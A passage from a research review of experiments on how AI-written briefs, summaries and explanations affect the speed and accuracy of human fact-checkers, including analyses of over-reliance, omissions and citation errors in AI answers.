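AVeriTeC dealt with this by adding a blind check. One person wrote the questions and answers and chose a verdict. Another person, who had not seen the fact-checking article, then chose a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the two disagreed, new people repeated both steps, and if they disagreed again, the claim was dropped from the dataset. Between 24% and 28% of the claims in the final dataset needed a second round. Some of these disagreements were probably about how to weigh the evidence, not about missing evidence.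 Even so, they show how often questions and answers that seem sufficient to their writer can lead a new reader to a different verdict, a problem that the reviews of Fan and colleagues' dataset would not have caught.

The possible hints matter most for the comparison between gold and generated briefs. Better models could probably produce better briefs, as Fan and colleagues took the gap to suggest, but some of the gap may come from information that no model could get from the claim. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) gives an idea of how much this matters, using a similar dataset. It distinguishes literal questions, which follow from the claim's wording, from implied ones, which require knowledge of the subject. The best model given only the claim and basic details about it recovered more than 70% of the human-written literal questions, but only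 18% of the implied ones. When a model was also given the professional fact-checker's reasoning, it recovered about half of the implied questions. Current models have far more knowledge than those of 2022 and can search before writing a question, so they would probably recover more.

This criticism applies less to generated QABriefs, because QABriefer wrote its questions for the test claims without seeing the fact checks. It could still find a late news story through its search, but so could anyone using the search bar. The finding that generated QABriefs beat search alone is therefore better evidence for briefs than the higher score of the gold QABriefs.

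### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same four kinds of brief. The closest later test, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that retrieved passages raised accuracy to 73%, from 59% among people who saw the claim with no evidence. Fan and colleagues compared passage briefs with a search bar, a much harder standard to beat, which may explain why their result looks like the opposite. Both results can be right if a passage is better than nothing but adds little for someone who can already search. Roitero and colleagues later compared summaries with full web pages and found that accuracy was similar but people completed more judgements with summaries.

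Briefs from today's systems may be closer in quality to the gold briefs than to QABriefer's. If so, the results from the gold condition, where 45% of people didn't search, are now a better guide to how people would use a machine's brief than the results with QABriefer's briefs.

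## Time saved by summaries and excerpts

Paid workers in the 2020 experiment finished about 20% faster with a brief, but some of them may have saved that time by not searching. Briefs that shorten the evidence can also save time by making the check less thorough. A checker who reads three paragraphs of a report instead of all of it may miss a line elsewhere that would have changed the verdict.

### Where the saving comes from

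Summaries and excerpts save the most time when the relevant passage is hard to find. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) measured this with judges' sentencing remarks from British murder cases, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. A tool called ELICIT picked out excerpts that might answer a question, such as whether the victim was vulnerable, and suggested an answer for a person to accept or reject. Longer remarks took longer to read in full, but checking the excerpts took 102 seconds on average whatever the length. For remarks of 4,000 words or more, this was about ten times faster than reading them in full.

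At that speed, the person using ELICIT found only 56% of the facts they should have found. When each of ELICIT's search methods offered up to three excerpts instead of one, the share rose to 78%, but the average time rose to 227 seconds. One of the researchers did the checking, and ELICIT used early language models, so these exact figures probably don't apply to current tools.

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining (2025)*, experts with AI help also extracted data from medical studies faster than those without it, and about as accurately. The AI help saved the least time on a study's basic characteristics, which are often in the abstract, and much more on trial results, which are usually deep in the main text.

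### What shortening can leave out

Even an exact quotation can mislead. In one of Butcher and colleagues' cases, ELICIT showed a sentence in which the judge declined to find a lack of premeditation that would count in the defendant's favour. The person checking it recorded the murder as not premeditated. In the full remarks, the judge had also declined to find a significant degree of planning that would count against the defendant. Mistakes like this were rare, at 5 in 260 judgements.

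A summary can leave out just as much, and the omission is harder to notice. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can omit a condition or quantity needed to understand it even when the source supports every sentence. For example, a summary of a crime report might correctly state that burglaries fell by 20% but omit that the police had changed how they count them. Even a careful reader of that summary would have no reason to be suspicious.

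Better models make fewer things up but don't necessarily omit less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal (2026)* tested models on questions about cancer research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, while smaller models made a few such errors. But the larger models omitted more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most.

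*OmitEHR* (2026) reports that omissions are now the most common fault in machine-written summaries of patient records. Two doctors reviewed summaries of 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions in each, including those that only one doctor confirmed. Patient records are usually much longer than news articles, so summaries of news probably leave out less that matters.

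Software can't yet find omissions reliably. Karkehabadi and colleagues' detector scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to about 0.6 after they adjusted for harmless rewording.

### Full web pages against summaries

In their 2025 experiment, Roitero and colleagues tested whether summaries make people less accurate. They recruited 200 paid workers in the United States and gave half of them full web pages and the other half summaries. Each worker judged six PolitiFact statements, plus one obviously true and one obviously false statement as an attention check. Five workers in each group judged each of the 120 PolitiFact statements, giving 600 judgements per group.

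When workers clicked on a search result, one group saw the whole page and the other saw a list of points written by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The model was prompted to describe the document and then give at least five points relevant to the statement.

| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that matched PolitiFact | 187 of 600 (31%) | 185 of 600 (31%) |
| Average distance from PolitiFact's rating | 1.27 levels | 1.30 levels |
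| Accuracy of the majority vote | 42% | 38% |
| Time for 600 judgements | 23.67 hours | 20.50 hours |
| Average time per judgement | 142 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Cost at $7.25 an hour | $171.60 | $148.63 |

Roitero and colleagues print the costs in pounds, but the amounts equal the hours multiplied by $7.25, so they must be dollars. They make a more important slip in their conclusion, where they write that workers with summaries completed nearly twice as many judgements in the same time. Their results show an increase of about 15%, which matches the times in the table.

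The saving may be this small because most workers read little. In both groups, about 85% opened only one link per statement, so a summary usually replaced a single web page. Workers also differed so much in speed that the choice between pages and summaries explained only about 0.4% of the variation in time. In the full-page group, 49% of people gave up at the start, compared with 38% in the summary group. Roitero and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, but if full pages put off impatient people, those who stayed may have been slower readers anyway.

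Workers in the two groups had similar opinions of the evidence. Those with summaries said slightly more often that they had based their verdict entirely on the evidence (262 judgements against 241), but they also said more often that they had considered it only slightly or not at all (92 against 62).

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Roitero and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or error between the groups, so chance could easily have produced the small gaps they saw. There could still be a real difference between summaries and full pages that was too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

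The 95% confidence intervals show roughly which true differences fit the data. For the average distance from PolitiFact's rating, the interval runs from 0.17 levels worse with summaries to 0.11 levels better. Workers with full pages were off by 1.27 levels on average, so summaries could have made the average error anywhere from 13% larger to 9% smaller. For squared error, which gives more weight to big mistakes, the interval runs from 25% worse to 11% better.

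Roitero and colleagues don't give an interval for the accuracy of individual workers, but a rough calculation from the 600 judgements in each group puts it at about 5 percentage points either way. A loss of 5 points would cancel at least half the gain that Fan and colleagues reported for briefs. To show that summaries are good enough, researchers would have to choose the largest loss they could accept and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Narrowing the range to 2 points either way would take about 4,100 judgements per group.

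The combined ratings give a little more reason for doubt. Summaries did slightly worse whether Roitero and colleagues combined the five workers' ratings by majority vote (38% against 42%), median (38% against 40%) or average (31% against 33%). These comparisons all use the same judgements, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence, and the gap in the majority vote is only 5 of the 120 statements.

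Workers with summaries agreed with each other more, except on statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire. Agreement was low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of around 0.3 or less, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Roitero and colleagues treat the higher agreement as a benefit, because summaries may help workers focus on the same key points.

But workers who read the same summary may make the same mistake, and a majority vote corrects errors only if different workers make different ones. Voting raised accuracy over individual workers by about 11 points when they read full pages and by about 7.5 points when they read summaries. Shared errors would explain the smaller gain, although the difference could also be due to chance.

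These workers were also not very accurate even with full pages, so summaries could not lower their accuracy much. A professional who reads the whole page and notices a qualification near the end could lose much more accuracy by switching to a summary.

### Checking a machine's answers against a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured more directly whether people notice errors when they have less to read. They gave 162 paid workers three news articles about threatened animals and answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from them. The answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Workers marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

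The model's real answers were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had it write plausible wrong ones and used those for about 30% of the answers. One article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

A third of the workers had the full article, another third had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the question and answer, and the rest had a machine-written explanation of the answer. The last two groups could not open the full article.

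| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Explanations saved 45% of the time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But workers with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, which suggests that they relied on the answers too much.

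Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to work out how many wrong answers each group caught. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *c* the share of wrong answers that they caught. With 70% of answers right and 30% wrong:

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*c*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes *a* and leaves 0.6*c* − 0.3. Therefore:

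*c* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%. The same formula gives 74% for the full article and 81% for the passages. It also works for other experiments, with twice the share of wrong answers in place of 0.6.

Irons and colleagues chart the share of wrong answers caught, and their statistical tests are consistent with these estimates. The explanation group did much worse than the other two, scoring 1.2 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.8 below the passages group. The estimates assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. If the true share was between 28% and 33%, the estimates would change by no more than about 3 percentage points.

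Workers with explanations didn't notice that they were missing more. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5, the same as with passages and slightly higher than with the full article.

The 40% figure is probably too low for machine explanations in general. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model asked only whether each answer was right would probably have flagged more of the errors. The instructions told workers that "A different AI will check the answer", so they had reason to expect an independent check, but GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote both the answers and the explanations.

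Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not cover every item in a list, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't confirm the whole answer preferred to reject it. That would explain why the passage group rejected more correct answers than the other groups.

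This task is much narrower than fact-checking. Workers compared an answer with one article, which they could assume was correct. They didn't have to find sources, judge their reliability or work out what a vague claim meant. The results therefore apply best to checking whether a brief's answers match their sources.

### When faster checking is a gain

The value of a faster check depends on which mistakes it adds. Per 100 answers, explanations saved about 34 minutes compared with the full article, but people accepted about 18 wrong answers instead of 8. Passages saved about 21 minutes, and people accepted about 6 wrong answers but rejected about 11 right ones instead of 6. A newsroom might accept the trade-off with passages, because wrongly rejecting an answer usually leads to a second look, while wrongly accepting one can put an error in print. These time savings are approximate because Irons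 and colleagues timed only correct judgements.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between explanations and full articles, especially when the machine is usually right. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the full-article group about 90%. Yet the explanation group would still have missed more than twice as many errors.

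People can check less carefully even when the text is no shorter. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw the answers with key facts highlighted, and others saw them without highlights. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students became better at recognising right answers (84% instead of 79%) but much worse at spotting wrong ones (55% instead of 72%). At these rates, highlights would raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

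Explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw a machine's explanation were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. They also caught more wrong answers than any other group, though only 47.5% of them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers could check each step of the explanation against the question. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanation replaced the article, so readers had nothing to check it against.

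This suggests that a brief is more likely to save time safely if it takes the checker straight to the relevant passage and leaves the rest of the source one click away. If it replaces the source, some of the time may be saved by skipping necessary checks. Roitero and colleagues' workers saved 19 seconds per judgement. They may have read the same facts in fewer words, or they may have missed facts that the summaries left out. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two groups only on statements whose summaries omitted something important.

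## What happens when the machine's explanation is wrong

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, workers who read a machine's explanation missed most of the wrong answers, but they only had to compare each answer with one article. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier paper by Si, Goyal and colleagues, found a similar weakness when people checked claims about the world. GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, wrote the explanations for that experiment in July and August 2023.

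### Reading the evidence or reading about it

Si and colleagues took 200 claims, half true and half false, from the FoolMeTwice collection. People had written these claims from Wikipedia to fool others, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

The 80 paid workers were split into five groups of 16. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, and the instructions discouraged searching the web. The groups saw different material:

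- the claim and nothing else
- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant
- a short explanation from ChatGPT, including its verdict
- two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
- the ten paragraphs plus the single explanation, with citations linking the two

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs that the second group read, so the experiment compares reading evidence with reading a machine's account of it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% when it didn't have the paragraphs.

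| What workers saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% (calculated) | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% (calculated) | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict, even for groups that never saw it. The calculated figures are averages of those columns, weighted 78% and 22%. The same method gives 76% for the explanation group, which scored 74%, so the calculated figures could be off by a couple of points.

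On average, workers were about as accurate with an explanation as with passages, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But this result depends on how often ChatGPT was right.

### How much a wrong explanation costs

When ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation accepted it 65% of the time, so they gave the right verdict only 35% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They also rejected 13% of its correct explanations.

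The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, since even workers who saw only the claim did worse on them, so the fair comparison is with other groups judging the same claims. On those claims, a wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with no help and by 19 points compared with passages.

Passages didn't fully protect people either, partly because ChatGPT and the workers were reading the same incomplete evidence. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of these claims, compared with 67.6% of the claims with missing evidence. Workers in every group that got help were also less accurate when evidence was missing. A fact-checker who reads only the passages the machine used is therefore not checking its answer fully independently.

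Workers spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When they caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7%). One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx.

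Workers who rejected a correct explanation had mostly relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One accepted a false claim about a music room for prisoners at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

The 35% figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 70 judgements and workers varied a lot. Each worker saw just four or five wrong explanations on average. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 47%, but even the top of that range is below the passage group's 54%.

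### Two attempted remedies

Si and colleagues hoped that showing people arguments for both sides would make them think instead of accepting a verdict. This reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right, because workers had to choose between two arguments and sometimes chose the wrong one.

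ChatGPT could make the wrong side sound convincing by inventing a fact. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, has the third-most wins of any manager in baseball history. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. A worker who saw only these two arguments had no way to find out which was right.

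Workers most often chose the side that seemed stronger (41.8% of the reasons they gave). In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer. For example, one false claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but ChatGPT acknowledged in both arguments that there was more than one. The remedy therefore worked partly because ChatGPT failed to argue convincingly for a falsehood. A better model might fail less often, which would make it harder for workers to tell which side was right.

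The other remedy was to show the passages along with the single explanation. Where the explanation was wrong, workers scored 43%, not significantly better than the 35% with the explanation alone. Where it was right, they scored 87% either way. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group shown only the passages, so they probably read the passages. When they judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, they usually credited the passages.

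Some people misjudged claims even when they had the evidence. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours and correctly concluded that the evidence didn't support eleven. A worker found only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true.

Si and colleagues concluded that adding explanations to passages brings no benefit over passages alone, which is probably too strong. The combination scored about 4 points higher overall by the calculation above, and with 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. The results suggest that the explanation swayed people towards its verdict even when they could see the evidence. When ChatGPT was wrong, the passage group scored 54% and the combined group scored 43%.

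### How accurate explanations have to be

Whether explanations or passages lead to better verdicts depends on how often the explanations are right. Let *p* be the share of explanations with the correct verdict. If workers behave as they did in this experiment, their expected accuracy is:

with explanations: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

with passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

Explanations come out ahead when the first figure is larger:

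0.08*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*)

*p* > 0.19 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.70

Compared with passages, a correct explanation raises accuracy by 8 points and a wrong one lowers it by 19. Explanations therefore have to be right about 2.4 times as often as they are wrong to match the accuracy people reach with passages.

| Share of explanations that are right | Expected accuracy with explanations | Expected accuracy with passages |
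|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 66.5% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 78% (ChatGPT in 2023) | 75.6% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| 95% | 84.4% | 77.8% |

ChatGPT was just above the break-even point with the Wikipedia paragraphs and well below it without them. A newsroom would therefore need to know how accurate a tool is on the claims the newsroom checks, using the evidence the tool can find. DeVerna and colleagues found in 2025 tests that GPT-4o's score on PolitiFact claims depended heavily on what it was given to read, so a single accuracy figure for a model is not very informative.

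The break-even point is only a rough estimate. Moving the 8-point gain and the 19-point loss by one standard error each, in opposite directions, can put it anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.90.

It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If 95% of explanations were right, 50 of every 1,000 claims would have a wrong explanation. Workers with explanations would make fewer mistakes overall than workers with passages, but they would misjudge about 33 of those 50 claims, compared with 23 for workers with passages.

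### Experiments with newer models

No experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this design, with the same five conditions and public claims to judge. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar subject, but its 208 participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and no group worked without AI. Other experiments repeat parts of the design with different tasks.

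In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to obscure yes/no and either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. GPT-4o wrote the answers in the summer of 2024, and half of them were deliberately wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

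Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Links raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% but lowered it to 68.2% for wrong ones. People clicked on any link only about a quarter of the time, so reading the sources can't explain all of the links' effect. Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which is why people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones.

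*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested one-sided explanations and two-sided ones, which argue for and against an answer, on Indian engineering entrance exam problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers, half of them wrong, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations. With one-sided explanations, people accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones.

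This is the same trade-off that Si and colleagues found, although the effect was smaller. With 25 people per group and about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each, chance could explain the 11-point reduction in over-reliance.

Dividing the loss from a wrong explanation by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one gives a similar break-even point for each of these experiments. The table shows how often explanations have to be right before the first option leads to higher accuracy than the second.

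| Comparison | Experiment | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or passages | Si and colleagues | 0.70 |
| Explanation or passages | Irons and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Explanation or links | Kim and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Passages with an explanation or passages alone | Si and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Links with an explanation or links alone | Kim and colleagues | 0.57 |
| One-sided or two-sided explanation | Si and colleagues | 0.60 |
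| One-sided or two-sided explanation | Palod and colleagues | 0.64 |

These figures are closer together than expected from such small experiments, and some of that agreement must be luck. Still, nothing in the results from four different tasks and several generations of models suggests that the original break-even of 0.70 was a fluke. The best models in Rothermel and colleagues' tests were about 90% accurate with search, well above every figure in the table. If people still behaved as they did in these experiments, a one-sided explanation from such a model would lead to more accurate verdicts on average than any of the alternatives listed.

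Explanations do not always involve a trade-off between accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They increased both when people could check the reasoning against the question, as with the law school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. When both increase, people do better with explanations than with bare answers, however accurate the machine is.

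Two-sided arguments may also work better when people can question them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts on a factual claim, and the person judging could question either one. The debates helped people assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports a benefit for people. These results don't contradict Si and colleagues' findings, because the workers in that study saw only two fixed paragraphs.

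### Why better models may move the break-even

The calculation assumes that only *p* changes as models improve, but the 35% and 87% could change too. They measure how people reacted to one model's explanations in 2023.

The errors that remain in newer models' explanations may be harder to spot. Workers in Si and colleagues' study often caught wrong explanations because the explanations contradicted themselves, which newer models' explanations probably do less. If everyone who caught an error this way had accepted it instead, accuracy on wrong explanations would have fallen from 35% to about 21%, and the break-even would have risen from 0.70 to about 0.80. Kim and colleagues also found that people were less likely to believe wrong explanations that contradicted themselves (three of the 12) than consistent ones.

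*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better models write more convincing wrong answers. Seven models answered maths problems and factual questions, and the study measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's justification. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the justification. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers.

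Training can have the same effect within one model. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model called Tulu at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong arithmetic answers that raters had accepted before seeing any justification. Before the model was trained on which answers people prefer, raters caught 71.7% of these errors after reading its justifications. After that training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all answers more fluent, including wrong ones.

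The raters in these tests were other language models. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 maths answers and found moderate agreement. The students were 83.6% accurate without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the justifications didn't help the students either. No one has yet tested whether people would also find a stronger model's errors harder to spot in explanations of news or political claims.

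Trust may also rise, because someone who has seen a tool give the right verdict 19 times out of 20 has good reason to trust it more than people trusted ChatGPT in 2023. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, although this doesn't show which caused the other.

More trust would do less damage to average accuracy than one might expect. If workers accepted every explanation, their accuracy would simply be *p*. Using the passage group's figures from before, explanations would win when:

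*p* > 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

*p* > 0.72

The break-even is almost the same as before, because people who accept every explanation stop rejecting right ones as well as wrong ones. But they also no longer catch any of the machine's errors, so a newsroom that pays someone to review a tool's verdicts would get no real check on them.

Passages could also improve, because better retrieval would find the missing evidence more often. That would help both the people who read the passages and the model that summarises them, so the break-even could rise even if people reacted to explanations as they did in 2023.

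### Readers shown a finished check

A fact-checker has to reach a verdict and can be given evidence and time to do it, whereas a reader scrolling through headlines sees someone else's verdict and decides whether to believe it. If a newsroom published machine-written checks directly, its readers would have to notice any errors themselves.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study by the four researchers who ran the 2025 PolitiFact tests. They showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), could choose whether to open it, or saw a fact-check written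 by a person.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. It had no live search, and DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the true headlines may have been harder to confirm because they were more recent and so less likely to be in its training data. Prompts that forced it to answer true or false did not make it more accurate overall.

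The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. ChatGPT's checks didn't improve discernment. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw the checks than among people who saw only headlines, but chance could explain the difference. Human-written checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

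ChatGPT's checks did harm in two situations. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. The second result is surprising, but it rests on only two headlines, while the first rests on four. The checks also did some good, making people 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

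The comparison with human checks is not entirely fair. ChatGPT gave a clear and correct verdict for only 21 of the 40 headlines, while the human checks always gave one and also commented on the publisher's reputation. The human checks may have worked better because they were right and definite, not because a person wrote them. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human checks a year later, with new participants.

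When ChatGPT's checks were optional, people who opened them were about 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The checks may not have caused the belief, since people chose which ones to open and may have opened them for headlines they already believed.

Newer models seem to do better with readers. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand tested language models' fact checks on 1,592 people in the United States. The checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. When people knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this was not true of checks from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Wrong checks could still do harm even if beliefs become more accurate on average. On a sample of 100 posts, the two bots' ratings agreed with those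 of human fact-checkers only 54.5% and 57.7% of the time, although the human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time.

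## Why errors in a brief go unnoticed

Experiments by Si and colleagues showed that people often accept wrong explanations even when they have the evidence in front of them. One reason is that some errors can't be detected by reading the brief, however carefully. Another is that checking takes effort, and people tend to check less when a machine is usually right.

### Five kinds of error

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the summaries that Google places above its search results with the pages they cite. The first two examples in the table come from the paper's data.

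| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or distorted fact | A summary had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit | Reading the cited page |
| Citation that doesn't support its sentence | A summary named AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentions AXS | Reading all the cited pages |
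| True quotation that answers a different question | A rate for all court rulings, next to a claim about appealed rulings | Comparing definitions |
| Omitted source | The 2020 brief on Social Security left out Francis Townsend's earlier campaign | A new search |
| Source that is itself false or machine-written | A web article that a language model wrote without any reporting | Tracing where the source got its information |

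The errors lower in the table generally take more work to find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking in the same way: a little effort catches obvious errors, while deeper checks need outside sources or an expert and take much more effort.

### How often AI answers misstate their sources

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 of Google's AI Overview summaries. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the cited pages. It found no proper support for 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 per summary. The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4% and didn't address 7.0%.

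Two people reviewed 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with 98. The 7.0% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues left out social media pages and couldn't read past paywalls. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true. The sites cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, but a site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether the claims matched it.

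Error rates are higher for research agents, which search many pages and write long reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the stated facts. This rate fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's dropped from 79% with a limit of two tool uses to 17% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's dropped from 80% to 58%.

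This test was strict because Onweller and colleagues treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark on which citations were accurate 78% to 94% of the time, and a third on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The error rate for AI citations depends on the length of the answer and on what counts as support.

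A conclusion can also overstate the evidence when every fact behind it has a source. For example, a report might turn "crime fell in two cities after the policy" into "the policy reduces crime". Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. On one set of research questions, their AI judge found material smoothing in 29% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% by Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

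One likely cause is that the agents seldom read the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full pages and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

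An error in a brief can go unnoticed because the cited page contains it too. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the sources the chatbots cited, detection software classed about 16% as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, and the detector makes mistakes too, but a reader who finds a brief's false statement repeated on the cited page may take it as confirmation. Other answers give the reader no source to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions cited none.

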